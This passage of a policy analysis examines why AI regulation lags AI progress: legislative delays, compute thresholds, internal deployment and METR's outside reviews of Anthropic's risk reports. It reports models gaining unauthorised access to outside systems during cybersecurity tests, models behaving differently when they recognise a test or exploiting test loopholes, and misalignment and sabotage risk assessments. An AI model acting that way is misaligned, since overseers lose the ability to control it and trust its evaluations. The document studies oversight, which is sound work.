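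Legislators introduced New York's RAISE Act, which also covers safety at frontier developers, in March 2025 and passed it about three months later, in June. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December, after six months of negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The agreed version set a starting date of 1 January 2027, 22 months after the bill was introduced, which gave companies twelve months to prepare.

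### How much AI changes during a delay

If time horizons double every *d* months, they grow by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) during a delay of *L* months. The table uses METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months and its earlier figure of seven. The examples show only how long each delay is, and the growth figures don't estimate how much time horizons actually grew during those months.

| Delay | Example of that length | Growth if *d* = 3.6 months | Growth if *d* = 7 months |
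|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Normal minimum wait before a US rule takes effect | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 months | AI Office's limit for deciding whether to take up a case | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | RAISE Act's wait for a signature | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | SB 53, from introduction to effect | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 16 months | Postponement for stand-alone high-risk systems | 22 times | 4.9 times |
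| 2 years | AI Act, from entry into force to general application | 100 times | 11 times |
| 4 years | Average of GAO's 16 rules | 10,000 times | 120 times |

Short legal waits matter little compared with the whole process. At the faster rate, removing a 60-day wait would reduce growth during the delay by about a third, while cutting a four-year process to two years would reduce it by 99%. But this calculation weights every month equally, and some months are more useful than others. An agency that saved two months by dropping public comments could lose its best chance to discover that a rule won't work.

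In this formula, growth depends only on the ratio of *L* to *d*. Halving a two-year delay reduces growth from hundredfold to tenfold, and so does doubling AI's doubling time. Making institutions twice as fast therefore has the same effect in the formula as making development half as fast, whatever the other drawbacks of each.

The last row shows why the table is not a forecast. Ten thousand times the current best of 27 hours is 270,000 hours, or about 135 years of full-time work for one person. METR has no tasks nearly that long. The trend could break long before then, or it could speed up, in which case the table would understate the growth.

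A time horizon also doesn't measure risk, so a model that can do tasks ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as dangerous. A rule can remain suitable even when the technology changes a great deal. A duty to report serious accidents, for instance, doesn't depend on how long a task the model can finish. The table shows how far one measure of AI capability might move before a rule applies, but not whether the rule will still be suitable by then.

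### Starting earlier or finishing faster

A government that wants to shorten the gap could start making rules earlier or bring them into effect faster once adopted. In a simulation, Kim (2026), *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, finds that starting early has a large advantage over faster implementation, but most of that advantage comes from how the model defines the two options.

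Kim's model has two S-shaped curves. One represents the spread of generative AI, which reaches its halfway point a year after ChatGPT's launch. The other represents the share of the technology that rules cover, which reaches its halfway point at *L* + *D*/2, or 2.67 years after the launch. *L* is the 1.67 years between ChatGPT's launch and the AI Act's entry into force, and *D* is the two years the original Act allowed before general application. Kim adds up the gap between the curves while AI's spread is ahead of the rules' coverage and calls the total the social burden.

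Taking a year off *L* cuts this burden by 64.2%, and taking a year off *D*, which halves the rollout, cuts it by 30.3%. Kim concludes that timing is about twice as effective as efficiency. But the formula for the midpoint uses half of *D*, so a year off *L* moves the midpoint a full year earlier, from 2.67 to 1.67, while a year off *D* moves it only six months earlier, to 2.17. Because an early start shifts the midpoint twice as far, it was almost bound to cut the burden by about twice as much.

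A fairer comparison would move the midpoint by the same amount each time. In Kim's equations, starting six months earlier cuts the burden by about 33%, while halving the rollout cuts it by 30.3%. Starting early still has an advantage, but a much smaller one than in the headline result.

Whether a faster rollout or an earlier start gives the larger cut also depends on the original length of the rollout. Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Act will take full effect four years after its entry into force. With *D* set to four years, halving the rollout moves the midpoint one year earlier, as does starting a year earlier. The same equations then give a cut of about 40% for the faster rollout and 38% for the earlier start.

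The labels are also misleading. Kim describes a smaller *L* as starting legislative discussions sooner, but measures *L* up to the Act's entry into force, more than three years after the Commission's proposal. The EU had begun legislating 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. Faster negotiation, which most people would call efficiency, could have shortened *L* by a year without an earlier start.

A deeper problem is that the model contains no bad rules. More coverage always reduces the burden, so acting sooner always helps, and the simulation offers no way to weigh an early mistake against a late correction. Kim applies the results to the Collingridge dilemma, which centres on that choice. Kim acknowledges that the model relies on theoretical assumptions and that its percentages illustrate a general pattern rather than predict actual outcomes. One assumption is that growth in computing power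 turns directly into effects on society, with no friction as people and firms adopt the technology.

Two laws that take full effect on the same day can protect people very differently before then, depending on which duties start first. A government can often bring some duties forward without shortening the whole process. The EU did this with the first bans in its AI Act, which applied six months after the Act entered into force. The duties on software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan will follow almost three years after the bans.

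## How AI rules go out of date

A rule on AI can stop working soon after it takes effect, even if everyone follows it. A number used as a proxy for danger may no longer reflect it, a definition may miss a new kind of system, a duty may begin at the wrong time, or the required precautions may address the wrong risks. Rapid technical change causes only some of these failures, and lawmakers could have foreseen others when they wrote the rule.

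### A number that stops tracking capability

Lawmakers want the strictest duties to fall on the most capable models, but nobody can test a model's capabilities before it is trained. They have relied instead on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. The European Commission, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable one at present.

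| Where | Training compute | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10^23 FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Normally counts as a general-purpose model, with duties on documentation and copyright | 2 August 2025 |
| EU | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumed to pose systemic risk, so the developer must also evaluate the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025 |
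| California | More than 10^26 FLOP | Transparency and incident reports, with further duties if the developer's yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | More than 10^26 FLOP | Similar to California, with the same revenue test | 1 January 2027 |

The EU's higher threshold creates only a presumption. The developer of a model above it can argue that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", and the Commission can designate a model below it.

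Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on 15 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Training compute is therefore roughly *C* ≈ 6*PD*, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens:

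6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

The model's estimated training compute is 10% below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%, so the true total could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25 floating-point operations, which is above the threshold.

The developer can then improve the model with more training, which the Commission does count. If a round of reinforcement learning takes another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the total rises to 1.05 × 10^25 and the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. But useful training can take much less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on selected data, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Adding 1% here brings the total to only 9.09 × 10^24, which is still below the threshold.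 According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), very little extra training can be enough to teach a model to benefit from longer reasoning.

The count also depends on who does the training. Under the guidelines, another company that modifies the model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP in this example. If it used 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the total training compute would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but neither company would normally have to notify anyone.

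Developers must count the compute they spend generating private training data, even data they throw away, but they can leave out several other contributions to a model's ability. These include failed experiments that taught their researchers something and separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning. Developers can also leave out the training of the "parent" model in distillation, which means training a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate a more capable parent. A distilled model can therefore stay below the threshold while inheriting much of the ability of a model far above it.

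Inference-time scaling improves results after training has ended. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, so the example model uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token and 2 × 10^15 for an answer of 10,000 tokens. If it solves a hard problem only 5% of the time, 100 independent attempts have a 99.4% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^100). Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller, and the user needs a way to recognise the right answer. But the 100 attempts use only 2 × 10^17 FLOP, about one part in 45 million of the training compute, and this inference compute doesn't count towards the threshold.

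In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) recommend counting inference compute because it can replace some training compute, though they caution that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure how much. A simple total of the two would reflect a model's popularity more than its ability, since after 45 million such questions the example model would have used as much compute answering as it did in training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. That would be a better measure, but somebody would have to choose the weights, and a new training method could make them wrong. Developers of downloadable models also can't control how much compute people use to run them.

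The threshold can also cover too many models. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and none known to be above 10^26. As developers use more compute, a fixed threshold covers more models that are no longer near the frontier. The lower EU threshold of 10^23 FLOP has similar problems. The Commission's own examples include a model with 600 million parameters that exceeds it, because its developer trained it on so much text, and one with 3.8 billion parameters that does not. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the consultation draft from earlier in 2025 had suggested 10^22. The Commission raised the figure tenfold after deciding that small academic models in its sample were unrepresentative.

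Training compute is still a reasonable first filter, provided that officials can also act on models it misses. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that laws built around large initial training runs could lose their effectiveness if returns from those runs kept diminishing. A year later, Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly came from later training and inference, but that larger initial runs still helped. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that compute thresholds remain useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look, but can't govern what happens after training.

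### A definition written for a different kind of system

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended use. It listed particular uses within areas such as law enforcement, including predicting whether someone will reoffend. It imposed no requirements on systems outside its categories. Verfassungsblog points out that the draft did not define general-purpose AI.

ChatGPT did not fit this scheme. The model behind it could sort job applications, write software or plan a meal, and its developer did not choose among these uses. The draft would have put most of the responsibility on whoever used the model for a listed purpose, such as a firm selling recruitment software, even though that firm had not trained the model and knew little about how it worked. Whether to regulate the models themselves became one of the most contested questions in the final weeks of negotiation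 in December 2023. Lawmakers created a separate set of duties for models that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", whatever their intended use.

Technical change was only part of the cause. OpenAI had introduced GPT-3, an earlier general-purpose model, in 2020, before the Commission published its draft. The biggest change after 2021 was in how many people used such models. The drafters had left out a kind of system that already existed but was not yet widely used.

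AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser, now raise a similar problem. Caputo argues that the Act's use of the word "model" is becoming a liability as systems and agents become significant sources of risk. The Act still covers the model inside an agent, because the Commission treats a model as being on the market once a product containing it is on the market. But much of an agent's ability can come from the software around the model, which gives it tools, a memory and a way to check its work. A company that builds this software around someone else's model uses no training compute, so the one-third test doesn't apply to it.

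That company may have duties as the maker of an AI system, but the Act's high-risk duties still depend mainly on listed uses. An agent for general office work may have no listed use, just as a chatbot had none in 2021. The model's developer must keep assessing systemic risks after release, which helps, but the developer may not know what other companies have built. California's SB 53 handles this case better because its definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from a frontier model combined with other software, if the model materially contributed, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

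Models that keep learning after release would also make the definition harder to apply, because it would be unclear when one model ends and another begins. The Commission treats everything a developer does after the start of the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. This prevents a developer from escaping its duties by renaming an update, but one legal "model" could change greatly over time.

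### A duty that begins at release

Under the AI Act, a company takes on duties for a general-purpose model when it makes the model available on the EU market. By then, it may have been using the model internally for months. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary revised in May 2026, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. More recently, OpenAI seems to have used GPT-5.5 internally before release, and Anthropic seems to have done the same with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Before release, a model can help build its successor, and someone could steal it. At METR's latest doubling time, time horizons more than triple in six months.

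Pistillo thinks it is unclear whether, and how far, the Act applies to internal deployment. The Commission's guidelines treat internal use as equivalent to release if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights. Using a model to answer customers' complaints would probably meet that test. Using one only to help engineers design the next model might not, especially as the Act has exemptions for research and development.

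Some duties under the EU AI Act apply before a model is released. A developer that expects to use more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model may have to notify the European Commission before training is finished. It is least clear whether the Act's duties apply to a company that doesn't release its best model, because the Act defines a provider as someone who puts a model on the market.

California and New York also define "deploy" as making a model available to others, and require a transparency report by that point. But they separately require large frontier developers to explain how they manage the risks of internal use, and to send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. California lets the company set a different reasonable schedule itself, while New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the regulator to agree to it.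 An earlier text of the RAISE Act counted using a model as deploying it, except when the use was for developing or evaluating the model.

Lawmakers could have closed this gap in EU law when they wrote the Act, so the speed of AI progress doesn't explain it. In 2023, while negotiators were still working on the Act, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 had been available internally for six months. Faster progress has made the gap more serious because internal models can now do more.

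### A checklist that covers the wrong risks

Lists of required precautions fail when the people who write them misjudge which dangers will matter. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company has repeatedly had this problem with its own voluntary safety rules. He says a fixed list will very likely leave out some of the biggest risks, while requirements that "turn out to matter very little" take up 95% of the compliance effort.

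The 95% figure is illustrative rather than measured, and Amodei doesn't say which requirements wasted the effort. As the head of a regulated company, he also has an interest in flexible rules. The example is still informative because Anthropic wrote its list with full access to its own models and strong reasons to avoid pointless work. A legislature would know less and find it harder to correct the list afterwards. Amodei gives this as a reason he earlier preferred transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures without prescribing them.

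He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules. His proposal would require outside testing of models above a compute threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Officials could block a model only for risks in these areas. This list is also fixed, but it covers dangers rather than precautions, so it leaves room for better tests. It would still fail if a serious danger appeared outside these four areas.

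California's SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If criminals used a model to commit a million separate frauds of $2,000 each, the losses would reach $2 billion but might not count as a single incident. California will review the law's definitions of frontier models and developers every year, but the review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

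### Which wording lasts longer, and at what cost

Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle in advance what people must do, from standards, which state an aim and leave officials or courts to apply it to each case. The EU's training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a rule, while the test behind it, "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", is a standard. The standard would have lasted longer because it applies whether a model's ability comes from a huge training run, distillation or longer reasoning.

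But a developer can't know before training whether its model will meet the standard, and regulators have to test the model to find out. Caputo therefore expected the compute number, which gives a clear cutoff, to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests. New York's Governor Hochul similarly complained that the original RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Vague duties are also harder to enforce, because a company accused of breaking one can plausibly argue that it read the law differently.

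A standard tied to the frontier can also go out of date, because it may stop covering a model that falls behind newer ones, even though that model can help an attacker as much as before. For such dangers, a fixed level of capability is a better test than a comparison with other models.

A May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, covered models likely to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024. Pistillo and Villalobos record that the final bill replaced this performance test with the compute figure itself and a minimum training cost of $100 million. The performance test would have continued to cover equally capable models as training became more efficient, but it would also have reached smaller and smaller developers as the cost of that performance fell. That is appropriate if the performance is dangerous in itself, but otherwise it is a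 heavy burden. Regulators would also have needed benchmarks that they and developers both trusted, whereas they can check compute against a company's records.

New York tried a narrower fix in the version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025, which covered distilled models with a compute cost above $5 million (Willkie, 2025). The amended law has no such clause. Naming a technique in a law gives companies certainty, but it only closes a loophole that lawmakers already know about.

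Duties to report serious harm are probably the most durable, because they don't depend on how a developer built the model. They are also fairly easy to enforce when the harm is visible. But they apply only after something has gone wrong, which is too late for a catastrophe.

Another option is to regulate companies instead of models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for this because the frontier keeps moving, and thresholds designed before reasoning models would have missed them even though they were plainly at the frontier. A duty on the company would still have applied when its methods changed. It can also cover internal use and how a company makes decisions, neither of which is specific to any one model.

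It is difficult to choose which companies a rule should cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study that helped shape SB 53, lists the number of employees, the cost of development, a model's test results and its number of commercial users as possible triggers for regulation. A regulator can easily check a company's size, but size is a poor guide to danger, since a small new laboratory could build a very capable model before it earns any revenue. California's legislature accepted this risk and wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies might one day require another law.

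New York has moved towards a threshold based on company size. Its original law applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and $100 million in total, and the amended law instead uses yearly revenue of $500 million, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Revenue is easier to verify than compute spending, and doesn't fall when training becomes cheaper.

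However, both states still use the model test. The heavier duties apply only to companies that meet the revenue test and have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and they cover only the models above that line. A developer with $10 billion in revenue whose best model used 9 × 10^25 FLOP has none of these duties, however capable the model is. Lawmakers could close this gap by using the compute figure only to identify companies, then requiring each company to assess all of its most capable models. Companies would be less certain which models to include, and regulators would have to check their choices.

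## Testing and outside evaluation when models change every few months

A law can require a company to assess its most capable models, but the assessment is useful only if someone finishes it before newer models replace them. In 2026, outside reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments took one to three months to appear. One review, published in October, agreed that the risk from misaligned models was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but that reason weakens as models improve.

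### The evidence dilemma

AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments therefore risk either entrenching useless rules or acting too late, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma."

Collingridge assumed that people would eventually learn a technology's effects, even if acting on that knowledge had become expensive by then. Evidence about a frontier model can arrive after its developer has replaced it, so a government that waits for evidence may be as unsure about the newer models as it was about the old one.

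In 2025, tests before release could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so several companies released their models with extra safeguards. This was reasonable because a company can easily remove a safeguard that later proves unnecessary. Repealing a statute is much harder, as the Delaney Clause showed.

### What a test involves

On 9 June, METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5. METR had limited access. It sent the model tasks through an API, the interface that customers' software uses, and Anthropic supplied a little extra information about the model's capabilities. An API lets testers see what a model does, but not how the developer trained it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that reproducing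 some tests may require the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

METR chose 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on Mythos 5's ability. A model that fails at a fairly hard task probably can't do a much harder and more dangerous one, so a short test can sometimes rule out a danger. But this reasoning works only if the model fails often enough. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved, and METR could not establish an upper limit.

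Testers also have to draw out a model's full ability. A model may fail a test because the instructions were unclear or because it lacked a suitable tool, so failure is good evidence of inability only after testers have seriously tried to help the model succeed. Solaiman said that a better harness, the software surrounding a model, could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. After release, thousands of users can look for a better harness than the one the testers tried.

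Evaluators need to compare models with people to interpret the scores. When a model solves a task, they can't tell much about the risk unless they know whether an expert would need ten minutes or two weeks to do it.

Interpreting test results requires judgement. METR saw Mythos 5 occasionally misread nuanced instructions and, on a separate research task, choose poor measures of success. The results fitted the existing trend in capabilities, and extra information from Anthropic supported that reading. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research on frontier projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, tests and information from Anthropic to make a more confident assessment.

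An evaluator such as METR can publish an opinion on whether a model should be released, but only the company, or a government with the necessary powers, can withhold it.

### How long outside reviews take

METR's reviews of Anthropic's own risk assessments document some of the time spans involved. METR (2026) reviewed the company's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers, and later reviewed a broader Anthropic report from the same month. Anthropic's next report came out on 14 August (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

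| Subject of METR's review | Anthropic's report | METR's review | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 29 days |
| Automated research | February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | More than two months |
| Misalignment | 14 August 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 67 days |
| Automated research | 14 August 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 83 days |

These are calendar days, so they include time spent waiting for documents and settling what METR could publish. They also cover reviews of a company's argument, which may take more or less time than testing a model from scratch. The sabotage review was quick given that its 29 days included a full round of criticism and correction. METR received a revised report from Anthropic on 3 March and reviewed that version too.

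The last two reviews were further behind the technology than the table suggests. Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July, 113 days before METR published its review of the section on automated research. METR's latest estimate is that time horizons double every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Anthropic had also released another model, Opus 5, after the July cut-off.

Some of this delay is avoidable. Before a new model is ready, companies and evaluators can agree on contracts, set up secure computers, measure how long the test tasks take people, and decide which results would stop a release. If they have enough computing power, they can then run many tests at once.

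Other steps are harder to shorten. A person attempting a 32-hour task needs four working days, however many others work in parallel. Testers trying to draw out a model's ability work in rounds, because they have to see how it failed before they know what to change. Interpreting the results often means asking the developer new questions. Evaluators must also invent tests for new dangers, and METR's staff have so far found little use for AI-written test designs. A June 2026 executive order envisages 30 days of early access for the US government, which is about as long as METR's quickest review and leaves little time to deal with unexpected problems.

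### How fast progress weakens the evidence

A test saturates when models score so high on it that it can no longer distinguish a very capable model from a slightly less capable one. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" in August, but with noticeably less confidence, and its best task-based tests had saturated. Evaluators can't use a saturated test to rule out a dangerous ability, though it can still show that a model is capable.

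If the longest tasks in a test are *k* times the best model's current time horizon, and the horizon doubles every *d* months, the horizon will reach the length of those tasks in *d* log₂ *k* months. When the longest tasks are four times the current horizon, this takes about 14 months if *d* is seven, but only about 7 months if *d* is 3.6. Each new set of tasks also takes longer to prepare, because people need more time to write, check and attempt longer tasks.

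Passing a test also means less if the developer has used the same test to guide training. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made this criticism of Anthropic's account of testing Claude 4. The company ran the same tests on many snapshots of the model during training and used the results to steer training. If a developer continues until a snapshot passes, the released model will pass even if the underlying problem remains.

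Suppose a test wrongly passes a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, one time in ten. If a developer tests ten misaligned snapshots of a model during training and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 65% (1 − 0.9^10). The real figure could be lower, because snapshots of the same model resemble one another and the errors would not be fully independent. It could also be higher, if training makes the model pass the test without changing its aims. Testing during training still helps developers find and fix faults, but they need different tests for the final check, preferably ones that outsiders have kept secret from them.

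Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues report that both this behaviour and the exploiting of loopholes in tests have become more common, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. In Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution traces part of the problem to evaluation methods designed for physical things with fixed properties. Tabassi is also concerned about chains of AI agents, in which one agent's mistakes become the next one's input. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that models' visible reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence.

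Test results can lose their value even if the model stays the same. A company may give a released model new tools or a better harness without anyone repeating the original tests. Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. In August Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers, a program that screens for dangerous material, had had a gap for eleven months. As a result, the company raised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk. Evaluators who checked the safeguards only on release day would learn little about a fault that appeared later.

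Some evidence about a model's risks emerges only after outside evaluators have published their review. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. METR published its review of that model's sabotage risk in March. Anthropic did not find the incident until August at the earliest, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), so METR could not have taken it into account.

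### METR's review of misalignment risk

In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR staff examined the argument for that rating two months later. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes their work as "relatively lightweight". The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. Its comments led to minor changes but altered no conclusions.

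Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims. Some are about what the models can do, for example that they are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Others are about the models' aims, for example that they are very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all situations without Anthropic knowing. Others are about safeguards such as monitoring, which Anthropic expects to limit the harm if a model misbehaves.

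Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because alignment training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only that version would probably have been too reassured.

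Limited capability is a strong reason to think a model is safe, because it holds whatever the model's aims are. But evaluators have to establish it again for each more capable model. Good evidence about alignment or monitoring might last longer, but METR found the evidence on those much less convincing. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that capabilities and behaviour change suddenly as models grow.

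Rare behaviour is difficult to rule out even with extensive testing. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, a new test with 1,000 runs would have only a 2% chance of producing even one case, so a clean result would be weak evidence that the behaviour is absent. The rate would not apply evenly across tests, however, because all three incidents came from tests that one outside partner had built and misconfigured.

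Outside review helped here before the reviewers had read anything. While gathering material for METR, Anthropic's staff noticed a set of transcripts that the company's first search had missed, which contained the January incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic committed to the idea in September 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says that a METR team has begun to receive such access. The company is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, which focuses on biological risks, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face.

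Six people from METR are taking part in the arrangement, according to EconoTimes. They work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but the company can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged communications and details of model architecture as examples. Anthropic decides what falls into these categories, but METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal the hidden information.

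On paper, these terms are much better than those for the assessment of research speed that METR published on 5 November, which let Anthropic redact anything non-public. How much they help will depend on how broadly Anthropic interprets the categories. Its announcement describes compute and training information as commercially sensitive, and outsiders would need that kind of information to check a claim about research speed.

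Funding is also a problem. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR did the research-speed assessment unpaid, but large teams at several companies would need steady funding. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including financially.

### Continuous access and company consent

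Embedded evaluators can see what a test before release will miss, such as models used only inside the company, changes to safeguards, and incidents that staff notice months later. They can also ask follow-up questions while the people who know the answers still remember them. When models change every few months, they save time by not having to start from nothing with each release.

If evaluators give every company's models the same one-off tests under the same conditions, other people can compare the results and perhaps repeat the tests. An investigation that follows whatever looks suspicious inside one company is much harder to compare with anything else. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) took an approach between these two, assessing the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a single four-week period. Because the assessment had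 fixed dates, it did not depend on when any company chose to release a model. Repeating it regularly would produce comparable results, while embedded evaluators could look into problems that arise between rounds.

Giving evaluators deep access also creates new targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May others tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. The risk is a reason to control how evaluators handle secrets, though a company could also use it as an excuse to keep evaluators out.

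Anthropic draws a comparison with bank examiners, who work inside the largest banks, but those examiners act for a public authority and the bank can't remove them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff. Gyges also questions METR's independence, citing its own disclosure that some employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

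METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence of its independence. In May it found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and in October it criticised the misalignment section while Anthropic still had a veto. But neither criticism stopped a release or did the company much harm. Stronger evidence would be a finding that threatened an important product, followed by Anthropic renewing METR's access.

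*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify, so evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can. This would help somewhat even if evaluators weren't perfectly independent, because outside scientists could judge the evaluators' work and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Rival companies could also learn which safety methods work. Redactions limit all of these benefits.

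Even with more published evidence, a company could still end its arrangement with embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes including embedded evaluators in legislation, which could remove that power. The law would also have to settle who chooses and pays the evaluators, whether they come from a public agency or from private assessors that a government authorises. If companies chose them, an evaluator whose findings delayed a release might not get another contract.

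## Whether speed or something else makes AI hard to govern

The speed of AI progress makes AI harder for every government to govern, but it can't explain why some have acted and others haven't. China had binding rules on generative AI less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared, while the US Congress had still not passed a general law on frontier developers almost four years later. Writers on AI policy have offered several other explanations of why AI is hard to govern, and each leads to different expectations.

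| View | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| AI changes too fast for governments | Governments fall behind on AI everywhere, but manage slower technologies well |
| AI spreads slowly, so there is more time than it seems | Serious harm comes only after wide use |
| Lawmakers write rules badly | Well-written rules keep working as AI changes |
| Governments lack political will, or industry blocks them | Governments facing the same AI act at very different speeds, and some slow technologies also lack rules |
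| Early rules are often wrong, so delay is useful | Later rules work better, and waiting costs little |

### Amodei's argument from speed

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares AI policy to the hobbits' attempt to rouse Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Four years before the essay, AI models could hardly program, but by the time he wrote it they were producing most of the code at leading AI companies. If the trend continues for another year or two, Amodei expects the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Congress can take several years to act, so all of this could happen while it considers a single bill.

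Speed may also affect when people notice the danger. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, then two years before models reach some dangerous level, the longest time horizon is only about 1% of what it will be at that level. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024, policymakers who looked at what AI could already do saw something like a new consumer app or cryptocurrency, and few of them could be persuaded to act. By the time the evidence convinces them, little time is left to write a rule. If this is right, speed is part of the reason political will is weak.

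Amodei's company sells AI, so his warning that AI could reshape the world also advertises the product. But he concludes that governments should be able to block his company's models, which would be an odd request if he only wanted to sell more of them.

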